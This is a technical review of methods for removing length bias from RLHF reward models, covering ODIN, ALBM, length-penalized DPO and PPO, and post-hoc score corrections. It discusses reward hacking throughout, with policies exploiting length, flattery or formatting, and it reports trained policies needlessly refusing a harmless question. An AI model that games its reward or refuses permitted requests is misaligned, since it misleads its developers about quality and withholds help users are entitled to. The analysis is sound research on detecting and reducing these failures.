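On held-out comparisons, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary reward model. Based on these figures, the method appears to solve length bias while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The abstract of the conference version of *ODIN* drops the word "almost" from the preprint's phrase "almost eliminates the reward correlation with length".

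A less noticed result in the same paper looks quite different. Chen and colleagues split the comparisons by which answer people had preferred:

| | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still picked the wrong one more than half the time. The gap between the two columns shrank from 47.5 points to 37.

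Some of this gap is legitimate, because labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of these comparisons and a reward model that agrees with them will usually pick it too. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. A model with ODIN's overall accuracy that picked the longer answer exactly as often as the labellers did would be right about 77% of the time when the longer answer had won and 55% when the shorter had, a gap of 22 points. By this measure, the skew in the data accounts for 22 of ODIN's 37 points, leaving an excess of 15. The same calculation gives an excess of about 26 points for the ordinary reward model, so ODIN removed less than half of it.

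Even the 15 points may not all be bias. When a model can't distinguish the better of two answers, it will be right more often if it favours the kind that usually wins, and it could identify that kind by detail or completeness rather than by length itself. The 22 points are only as legitimate as the labels. If labellers gave too much credit to length, a model that matches their rate reproduces their mistake. The split can't separate these cases, but it does rule out reading the −0.03 to mean that the quality head no longer favours either the longer or the shorter answer.

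The score picks the longer answer 73% of the time despite having no correlation with length, most likely because the correlation pooled across prompts differs from the correlation within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, with rewards of 0 and 1. The correlation between reward and length over all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher.

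ODIN's training can reduce the correlation between reward and length without changing which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The length loss uses batches that mix many prompts, and the ranking loss doesn't change if the scores of all answers to a prompt shift by the same amount. The network can therefore reduce the correlation by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that tend to get long ones.

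The rank correlations fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues also reported Kendall's τ, which compares answers two at a time. It fell from 0.422 to 0.008. Ignoring ties, that means the longer of two answers drawn from the whole test set had the higher score 71% of the time before and 50% afterwards. For two answers to the same prompt, the corresponding figures are the 78% and 73% above. Nearly all of the improvement was in comparisons between different prompts, which reinforcement learning never makes. (This assumes that both sets of figures cover the same test data and the same head, as the paper implies.)

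The reward can also still depend on length if the relation between them is curved. If the reward peaked at 200 tokens and fell off equally on both sides, it would have no correlation with length over answers spread evenly around 200, but a policy could still gain by aiming for 200 tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that the rank correlations disappeared even though they had trained only against the linear one, but a rank correlation also misses a peak in the middle. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between reward and length and trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve. With Qwen2.5-7B, their accuracies were 74% and 66%, much more even than ODIN's 79% and 60% on the same data. This suggests that the linear correction had left some dependence on length, though their method differs from ODIN in other ways too.

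Requiring that a reward not depend on length is stricter than requiring that it not correlate with length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) ask what would happen to the reward if the same content took fewer words. In the extended version, they write the goal as ∂R/∂L ≈ 0 with ∂R/∂C ≠ 0, where L is length and C is content. Checking this requires pairs of answers that differ only in length, and ordinary human comparison data contains very few of them.

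### Conflicting replications

Several groups have since trained their own versions of ODIN, and two report accuracy in enough detail to repeat the calculation above. Each cell gives the ordinary reward model's figure, then ODIN's. The last column is calculated from the others, with the labellers' own rate in brackets.

| Data and model | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Overall accuracy | Picks longer answer |
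|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen: OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | 87% → 82% | 39% → 45% | 70.1% → 69.2% | 78% → 73% (66%) |
| Zhao: Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B | 81% → 79% | 57% → 60% | 70.1% → 70.1% | 65% → 63% (58%) |
| Zhao: Anthropic dialogues, Gemma2-9B | 81% → 77% | 48% → 57% | 66.4% → 67.8% | 69% → 63% (58%) |
| Bu: WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 81% → 55% | 36% → 61% | 62.2% → 57.9% | 73% → 48% (56%) |

In the first three rows, ODIN made a modest correction for length with little or no loss of accuracy. On WebGPT it overcorrected, picking the longer answer less often than the labellers did, and its accuracy was only 7.9 points above chance, compared with 12.2 for the ordinary model.

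Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learn little from WebGPT apart from length, so removing length leaves less signal for predicting preferences. How well the method works evidently depends on the data, even with the same base model.

The remaining correlation with length also depends on the dataset used to measure it. Bu and colleagues tested reward models trained on WebGPT on two other datasets. ODIN's correlation with length was −0.07 on WebGPT, 0.10 on Stack and 0.23 on Anthropic's dialogues. The ordinary reward model's was 0.36 on Stack and 0.66 on Anthropic's dialogues, so the correction partly carried over. Changing the base model had just as large an effect. With Llama-3-8B, ODIN changed the correlation from 0.44 to −0.13, a slight preference for short answers, but with Vicuna-13B it changed only from 0.27 to 0.23. The correlation could shift again on answers from an optimized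 policy.

Bu and colleagues then ran PPO and had GPT-4o compare the ODIN policy with the policy from the ordinary reward model. The ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons, lost 31% and tied the rest. It did worse on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer (26% wins to 40% losses) and better where they had preferred the shorter one (30% to 22%).

This result may be compatible with the original one, because the two experiments compared policies differently. Chen and colleagues compared them at equal length, while Bu and colleagues compared them at the same training step, when the ODIN policy's answers averaged 206 tokens and the other policy's averaged 261. Since the ODIN policy nearly tied with answers a fifth shorter, it could well score higher at equal length. Still, a developer who swaps in ODIN and changes nothing else may see no overall gain.

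Kim and colleagues got a worse result with OpenLLaMA-3B, an older and smaller model. The policy trained against ODIN had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19.0% for ordinary PPO and 17.0% for the starting model before reinforcement learning. Training against ODIN also halved the length of the model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that a failed re-implementation can't be ruled out.

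The reward model's benchmark score gives some support to that suspicion. It scored 49.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50%. But the ordinary reward model scored 48.6%, and the one behind Kim and colleagues' best policy, which they trained on rewritten answers, scored only 50.6%. A poor benchmark score therefore can't explain the failure by itself. I would put little weight on this replication either way.

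ODIN's failure here says more about this particular run than about the method.

Zhao and colleagues found small gains from ODIN. When they used it to choose the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate was 71.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 68.3% for the ordinary reward model, and 63.5% against 62.9% with Gemma2-9B. When they used the reward models to relabel data for DPO, the gains were below one point. Choosing the best of eight answers moves the policy only about 1.2 nats from its starting point, so these experiments show how ODIN behaves under light optimization.

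### Adding length back for some prompts

Bu and colleagues think that discarding the length head is itself the mistake. A request for an explanation may call for a long answer, while a narrow factual question doesn't, and ODIN treats both alike. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight, g(x). The reward is

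r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x) · r_L(x, y).

The ranking loss applies to this combined reward, and the length and orthogonality losses are the same as ODIN's. Another loss trains each head to predict people's choices by itself. The policy then trains against the combined reward, which still includes the length head.

On WebGPT, ALBM was right 63.2% of the time, slightly more than the ordinary reward model's 62.2% and well above ODIN's 57.9%. It was wrong less often than ODIN on pairs where people preferred the longer answer (30% against 45%), but more often where they preferred the shorter one (47% against 39%). The policy trained with ALBM using PPO wrote answers averaging 228 tokens and beat the ordinary policy by 37% to 28%, with an advantage on both kinds of prompt.

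Bu and colleagues also tested dependence on length more directly, using four Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ODIN was less sensitive to the edits than the ordinary reward model. ALBM's sensitivity varied between forums in roughly the way human ratings did, which is what the prompt-dependent weight should achieve.

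The accuracy gain is less reliable than the WebGPT result suggests. ALBM also beat the ordinary reward model on Anthropic's dialogues, but it did worse on Stack and with both of the other base models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a better length-controlled win rate for its own method than for ALBM or the product of experts, which it uses as baselines.

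ALBM also lacks ODIN's main protection. The weight depends on the prompt, not the answer, so where the weight is high, the tenth page earns as much extra reward as the second. A policy under strong optimization could pad its answers to those prompts. Length didn't grow out of control in the single PPO run, but that run doesn't show how the policy behaves under much stronger optimization.

### Missing measurements

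Chen and colleagues considered the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues had used, but chose GPT-4 and human raters because they wanted to test policies trained on real human preferences. They therefore did not measure a gold reward as optimization increased. Their choice is reasonable for comparing methods, but a Pareto front can't show overoptimization. It keeps only the best score at each length, so a run that peaked and then got worse contributes only its peak.

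Chen and colleagues also used length as their indicator of reward hacking, because answers tend to get longer when hacking happens. The indicator stops working once length no longer raises the reward. If an ODIN policy learned to add headings, flatter the user or sound more certain than it should, its average length could stay the same, and GPT-4 might even give it a higher win score. They did not track any of these features in the policy's answers, and they leave other kinds of hacking to future work.

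The runs in the ODIN paper could have partly shown whether the policy exploits other spurious features once length is no longer rewarded. Each run lasted 702 updates, and the paper evaluates up to three checkpoints from it. Plotting the win score against KL divergence over a longer ODIN run would show whether quality eventually falls while length holds steady. Counting headings, flattery and expressions of certainty at each point would show which of them the policy had started to use more.

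## Length-penalized training across a range of optimization

Researchers have trained DPO policies with and without a length penalty at several KL budgets, and compared how the win rate changed as the policies moved away from the starting model. This comparison, which is missing for ODIN, is the closest experiment so far to a direct test of whether overoptimization persists after length is removed.

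### Adding a length penalty to DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective and subtracted a cost for every token:

maximize E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α is the price of each one. The reward r is still the one that explains people's choices, so it includes any credit they gave to length. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with the reduced reward in the exponent:

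π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β).

Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in the preference loss, as it does in ordinary DPO. With h(y) for the implicit reward β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the loss is

Loss = −E[log σ(h(w) − h(l) + α(|w| − |l|))].

Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

The length term is positive when the preferred answer is longer. Because the term only helps to predict the label, the policy has less left to learn from those pairs.

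This is the product of experts that Shen and colleagues used, with a fixed formula in place of the small network that absorbs length. But here someone has to choose α, because the preference data don't determine it, and a poorly chosen α corrects for length too much or too little.

### Shorter answers and mixed win rates

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries that people had compared. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 for dialogues and 38 against 35 for summaries. But ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Adding the length penalty brought the average down to slightly above the starting model's.

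GPT-4 then compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the dataset. At a given β, Park and colleagues found that the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogues and lowered it slightly on summaries, but they considered neither change statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues dispute this for summaries at β = 0.05, the loosest KL constraint in the experiment, where they read the win rate as falling from about 56% to about 45% with the smaller penalty and 44% with the larger. With 256 comparisons per policy, an 11-point gap is roughly 2.5 standard errors, so Lamparth and colleagues are probably right, although each figure comes from a single training run.

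The paper's headline improvements, close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries, come from another comparison, between a penalized policy with a small β and an ordinary policy with β = 0.5 whose answers were about as long. The penalized policy had moved further from the starting model, so the penalty allowed more optimization without longer answers. That is useful, but the comparison doesn't show what happens when optimization goes too far.

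The best evidence for the penalty is a longer training run on dialogues, with two passes over the data and β = 0.1. Under ordinary DPO, the win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, when the answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, length and KL divergence kept growing but the win rate did not. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily through both passes and ended higher, with answers a little over half as long as ordinary DPO's. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler features.

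The length-penalized policy kept improving while the ordinary policy peaked early, which could mean that length caused the early peak. But the penalized policy finished at less than 40% of the ordinary policy's KL divergence, so it may have kept improving because it had not yet diverged far enough to get worse.

### Win rate against KL divergence

Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimization in DPO-type methods across a wider range of optimization. Three of the four people who had proposed the length penalty worked on the study, so they had no obvious reason to want the penalty to fail. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β. They evaluated each model four times during a single pass over the data and once at the end, using GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those in the dataset.

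Without a length penalty, the win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, and the largest model declined the least.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and its win rate also rose and then fell. They concluded that the penalty changes the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but "does not alleviate reward over-optimization and might even exacerbate it". The penalized policies did better once the win rate was corrected for length, but on the raw win rate they did worse than the ordinary policies in what the paper calls the "lower KL constraint region". Judging by similar wording elsewhere in the paper, this appears to mean the runs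 with the weakest constraint, which moved furthest from the starting model. The 11-point drop that Lamparth and colleagues noticed in the earlier experiment also occurred at the weakest constraint, with the same dataset and a model of the same size.

The fall did not shrink, so the unexplained share would be near 100% if the penalty had removed length and changed nothing else. An exact share can't be calculated because the paper's discussion of the experiment doesn't give the heights of the peaks or the depths of the falls. There are also good reasons to doubt that the penalty removed length and nothing else.

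### Length and the implicit reward

To see how closely the implicit reward followed length, Rafailov and colleagues fitted the regression

log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = γ|y| + ε

to summaries that each model wrote for held-out prompts. They fitted it separately for each model size and checkpoint, and recorded R², the share of the variance in the log ratio that length accounts for. R² was higher for smaller models, and higher at smaller KL budgets. Their hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on the simplest features available.

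The paper does not connect this result to the falling win rate. But for a given model size, overoptimization is worst at large KL budgets, where length accounts for the smallest share of the implicit reward. This suggests that something other than length causes most of the change at those budgets, so a length penalty would not be expected to stop the win rate from falling.

This inference is weaker than it looks. Comparing model sizes suggests the opposite, because the smallest model had the highest R² and the worst overoptimization. R² also measures only the share of variance due to length, so it can fall even as length's effect grows. For example, if the variance due to length doubles while the total variance quadruples, R² halves. The regression makes it less likely that length alone causes the decline, but length could still cause a good part of it.

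Park and colleagues had run a similar regression on penalized policies, and their results cast more direct doubt on the penalty. On the answers in the preference data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a strong penalty made the correlation negative. On answers the policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the β = 0.1 runs they discuss, which included ordinary DPO. For penalized policies alone, Lamparth and colleagues report 19% to 37% in 11 of 12 settings. So the penalty appeared to work on the preference data but failed on the policies' own answers, which are the ones that matter for overoptimization. A policy could still have been exploiting length when its win rate fell.

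But some of this correlation would appear even in a policy with no preference for length. The log ratio of an answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. When the policy writes the answer, the token log ratios are positive on average, because their average is the KL divergence per token, so a longer answer tends to have a larger log ratio. Answers from the dataset don't have this tendency, which may be why Park and colleagues found a strong correlation only on the policies' own samples.

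A rough calculation shows that the effect could be large. Suppose the log ratios of different tokens are independent, each with variance v, and that summaries average 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 14, close to the figures for TL;DR. For small changes to a model, the average log ratio per token is about v/2. With v = 0.1, the KL divergence is 2 nats and length explains 11% of the variance in the summed log ratio; with v = 0.5, these rise to 10 nats and 38%. An R² between 19% and 37% is therefore about what one might see even if the penalty had worked perfectly.

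The same arithmetic makes R² rise with KL divergence, but Rafailov and colleagues found a higher R² at small budgets. That result therefore looks like a real effect of length. The smallest model's high R² is harder to interpret, because that model also moved furthest from its starting point.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also traces part of the problem to DPO itself, proving that its optimization process is sensitive to length. The proposed fix changes how the loss calculates an answer's likelihood instead of adding a penalty for each token. It shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance, which suggests that a constant per-token penalty is not the best correction. But that comparison covers the quality of trained models, not whether quality eventually falls as KL divergence grows.

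### Other reasons for the win rate to fall

DPO policies might get worse without exploiting any spurious feature. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset, which contains a tiny fraction of possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons, one in which A beat B and one in which B beat A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy can meet this condition by giving A and B half the probability each, or by putting nearly all of it on C, which is in neither comparison, and splitting the rest evenly between A and B.

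They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, lowered the probability of both sequences and moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data. Nothing in this toy problem corresponds to length or formatting. If language models behave the same way, their answers could get worse because probability has shifted to responses not in the data, and debiasing would not prevent that.

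Comparing training methods gives this explanation some support. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, which pulls the difference in implicit reward toward a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger differences. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization. Both methods used the same preference labels, in which the longer response won slightly more often, so the size of the decline must depend heavily on the loss function. Shortcuts may still play a part, because IPO also kept policies closer to the starting model, which left the policies less opportunity to exploit any.

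A badly chosen length penalty could also cause a decline by itself, and would do the most damage at large KL budgets. In the formula for the optimal policy, β divides the length penalty along with the reward. Suppose the correct penalty is 0.04 per token and a researcher sets it at 0.05. For two answers that differ by 20 tokens, the error is 0.2 points of reward. At β = 0.5, this makes the shorter answer about 1.5 times as likely as it should be, relative to the longer one. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55. An overcorrection that is harmless under a strong KL constraint can therefore be serious under a weak one. The penalized policies did badly under weak constraints, which would fit overcorrection at least as well as exploitation of another feature.

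GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers, so it probably underrates the penalized policies relative to the ordinary ones. This makes the suggestion that the penalty worsens overoptimization the least secure part of the result. The judge's bias is a poorer explanation of why the penalized policies' win rate fell at all. Their summaries would have to get steadily shorter as KL divergence grew, and in Park and colleagues' experiment these policies still wrote slightly more than the starting model. With ordinary DPO, the answers kept getting longer while the win rate fell, so the bias would tend to make the decline look smaller.

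Lamparth and colleagues report that *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* later applied the penalty to a much larger model, Llama-2-70B. Its outputs became shorter, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval stayed flat or fell. Its score also fell on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations whose judge doesn't adjust for length. Because the AlpacaEval win rate does adjust for length, a judge's preference for longer outputs is unlikely to fully explain why it didn't rise. But the test compares only finished models, so it doesn't add a second curve to the one from Rafailov and colleagues.

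### A length penalty in PPO

Under PPO, probability can't shift to untested responses in quite the way it does under DPO, because the reward model scores whatever the policy starts to generate. If quality still falls with a length penalty, errors in the reward model are a more likely cause.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, ran this experiment on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and used the penalty from Singhal and colleagues, which adds (1 − length/N)σ to the reward, with N set to 250 tokens. As training went on, they had GPT-4 compare each policy with its starting model on AlpacaFarm prompts.

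With ordinary PPO, the win rate fell sharply late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined in the later stages. A KL penalty prevented most of the decline but also limited how much the policy improved. The curves show when the win rate fell, but the text gives no numbers for this.

The paper's other comparisons give a rough estimate of the effect's size. Miao and colleagues compared each policy with one trained by their own method, EPPO, which measures how much the total size of the network's activations shrinks across its final layer and penalizes any change from the starting model's value. The table gives each policy's score against EPPO on AlpacaFarm, calculated from their results with ties counted as half a win.

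| | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26% | 28% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 22% | 32.5% | 28.5% |
| PPO with length penalty | 29% | 37% | 31.5% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 34.5% | 40% | 35% |

The length penalty helped on all three models, closing between 46% and 60% of the gap between ordinary PPO and PPO with a KL penalty. If that gap mostly reflects overoptimization, then controlling length prevented about half of the damage. This estimate is crude because the KL-penalized policy is not the ordinary policy at its peak, win rates against a third policy are not strictly additive, and the researchers picked the best of five KL coefficients. In the DPO experiment, by contrast, the penalty did not visibly reduce overoptimization.

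GPT-4's preference for length probably doesn't explain the ranking, because two human annotators judged the policies similarly. They preferred EPPO 54% of the time and the length-penalized Llama policy 17% of the time, compared with 58% and 16% for GPT-4.

Miao and colleagues also combined EPPO with ODIN, which gives indirect evidence on the question the ODIN experiments left open. With an ordinary reward model, EPPO beat plain PPO by 76% to 7% on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. With an ODIN reward model, it still won by 67% to 8%. If the policy had mainly been exploiting length, removing length from the reward should have reduced EPPO's advantage much more. The result suggests that substantial overoptimization remained, unless EPPO improves policies for other reasons. It might, since the researchers liken it to methods that help a policy explore by keeping its outputs varied.

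The length penalty reduced padding, but Miao and colleagues point to excessive caution as a remaining problem. One of their prompts asked how serial killers had avoided capture for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. The starting model answered, but the ordinary PPO policy refused and wrote a long paragraph urging the user to seek professional help and disconnect from the internet. The length-penalized policy also refused, in three sentences. On a question about soil for cacti, the ordinary policy digressed into advice on moving succulents outdoors, while the length-penalized policy gave a short, relevant answer.

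The penalty may even encourage refusals, because they are short. With N at 250, a 50-token refusal gains 0.8 standard deviations of reward over a 250-token answer. The penalty can't be the only cause of needless refusals, since ordinary PPO also produced them, and the reward model had learned from data in which refusing was often the preferred response. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label needless refusals, irrelevance and repetition in the outputs of ordinary PPO and EPPO, but they did not report these labels for the length-penalized policies. Without such counts at several points in training, we can't tell whether the penalty failed to remove a fault or made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues found in a 2026 GRPO experiment that a length penalty could worsen overconfidence.

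## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

Length balancing and ODIN both require training a new reward model. Many developers instead download one that someone else has trained, often without the preference data used to train it. Two methods can correct such a model without retraining it. One estimates the bonus the model gives for length and subtracts it from the score. The other removes a direction from the internal features that the network's last layer uses to compute the score.

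### Subtracting a curve of reward against length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(|y|).

Here q is the reward the model would give without the bias, and b is a bonus that depends only on the length |y|, measured in characters. Nobody can observe q and b separately, so estimating b requires an assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that answers of different lengths to the same prompt have the same q on average, so a 2,000-character answer is on average as good as a 500-character answer to the same question. They also assume that b changes slowly with length and that the data contain enough answers of every length.

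If all this holds, any tendency for longer answers to score higher is bias. The simplest estimate of the bias at a given length is the average reward of all answers of about that length. The main version uses LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. For each answer, LOWESS fits a straight line to the answers closest in length (a third of the dataset in the larger experiments), giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then refits a few times, giving less weight to answers far from the curve so that outliers don't distort it. The corrected score is the reward minus the height of the curve at that answer's length. The correction needs no human labels and takes 30 seconds for 300,000 scores on one processor.

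A curve can follow the nonlinear relation between length and reward that Zhao and colleagues found, and it adapts to each reward model's scale. A flat penalty of 0.001 points per character does neither. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models, the flat penalty made one reward model's ranking worse and hardly affected another's.

The assumption about quality is doubtful, since longer answers often contain more information. Where the assumption fails, a developer can change the method's multiplier for the curve, but can't determine the right value from unlabelled scores.

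On RewardBench, the correction reduced the average size of the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023 over 33 reward models. The best version, which applied the flat penalty before fitting the curve, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, though a few models lost up to about one point. Fitting the curve to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points. The accuracy gains support the method, because the fit never used the labels. The near-zero correlation is much weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same responses they used to fit each curve.

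They also used the corrected scores for training. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. With one of the reward models, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 41.0% using the original scores, 48.4% using the flat penalty and 50.5% using the curve. For Gemma, the curve added about seven points. Most of Llama's gain therefore came from correcting for length at all, and using the curve instead of the flat penalty added about two points.

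### Removing a direction from the last layer

Fein and colleagues leave the relation between length and reward unspecified. A reward model turns an answer into a long vector of features, h, and its last layer usually computes the reward as a weighted sum, w · h. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, looks for the direction in h that represents a bias:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same question that differ in the unwanted feature. For length, the pairs are the concise and wordy correct solutions from their school mathematics test.
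2. Average h over the wordy solutions and over the concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to unit length. This gives the probe, p.
3. When scoring any new answer, replace h with h − (p · h)p, which has no component along p.

With a linear last layer, the corrected reward is

r − (p · h)(w · p).

So this method also subtracts a bonus. The factor p · h measures how strongly the feature is present in the answer, and w · p measures how much weight the model gives it. If the model gives it no weight, w · p is zero and the score doesn't change.

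The length probe largely removed the overcorrection in newer reward models. On wordy correct answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 76% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71% to 81%, while Skywork-Llama-8B's two-point gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point in all four newer models. The older DeBERTa model's accuracy on wordy answers fell from 84% to 47%. Without its preference for long answers, it did no better than guessing on them, as was already the case with concise answers.

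The uncertainty probe had the largest effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 23 points on average. With the probe, the penalty ranged from +1.8 to −3.6 points. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the corrected models still preferred the direct version of a correct answer on questions they could answer. On questions they got wrong, they preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20. The probe seems to have removed a general penalty on hedging and left scores that more closely reflected the model's own confidence.

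The probe had mixed results on position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics, it reduced the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it made no difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The reward models were still sycophantic. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the models preferred agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one dataset, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%, and its agreement with correct ones fell from 57% to 17%. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with wrong suggestions more often than before. The probe can't separate deference from recognizing a correct suggestion,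 because both lie along the same direction.

Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as too complex for a single probe, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from h, removed the direction it found, and trained another. After one removal, the scores were 0.53 to 0.62 for style and 0.51 to 0.77 for length, where 0.5 is chance, so a single direction accounted for style at least as completely as for length. Style was harder to detect to begin with, which may mean that much of it is nonlinear, but they report no attempt to remove it by projection.

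### Combining the probes

Fein and colleagues removed several biases at once by making the probes perpendicular to each other and projecting out all of them. Removing length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, no more than removing length alone did. They count a loss of under five points as acceptable. That is lenient, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but no model lost more than 1.9 points.

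Combining the length, position and uncertainty probes changed the size of the rewards more than it changed accuracy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses fell from 10.7 points to 5.5, mostly because of the position and uncertainty probes. Halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of responses, but in KL-regularized training it has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. A policy trained against the combined correction might therefore stay closer to its starting model and overoptimize less, even if the probes removed no bias. A fair comparison would have to match policies by KL divergence rather than by β.

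The right amount to remove can also differ between models. In a test of stated confidence, each reward model chose a label of low, medium or high confidence for an answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and actual accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. It cut Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left that correlation unchanged.

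### Retesting both methods with best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues compared the two methods in a setting closer to how developers use reward models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, with and without each correction. They fitted the corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 others. They built new length probes for AlpacaEval from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt. Three of the five researchers had helped develop the probe method, so the comparison was not neutral, but they ran the curve with its original default settings.

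The curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length, the measure Huang and colleagues had used, from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation, which is the one that matters for best-of-n, rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare the answers chosen after correction with those chosen before, so 50% means no change.

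| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After curve | After probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

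The curve turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. With the curve, two of the five reward models selected worse answers, two selected slightly better ones, and one showed no clear change. With the probe, four of the five selected better answers.

These effects are small. All the win rates for the curve are within two points of 50%, and the length-controlled win rate can itself shift with answer length. School mathematics gives a firmer measure because the answers can be checked. On 807 problems, the curve lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, mainly because AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe raised the average to 62.8%, but that whole gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. The retest is fairly good evidence that subtracting a curve can do harm, but weaker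 evidence that the probe improves a modern reward model's choices.

### Why the correlation changes sign

The reversal also occurs in a small example. Prompt A has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 0 and 1, and prompt B has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 4 and 5. The line of best fit through all four points rises by 0.018 per token.

| Answer | Length | Score | Height of line | Corrected score |
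|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shorter | 100 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, longer | 200 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| B, shorter | 300 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| B, longer | 400 | 5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

The correction reduces the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.98 to exactly zero. But the longer answer to each prompt, which used to score 1 point higher than the shorter one, now scores 0.8 lower.

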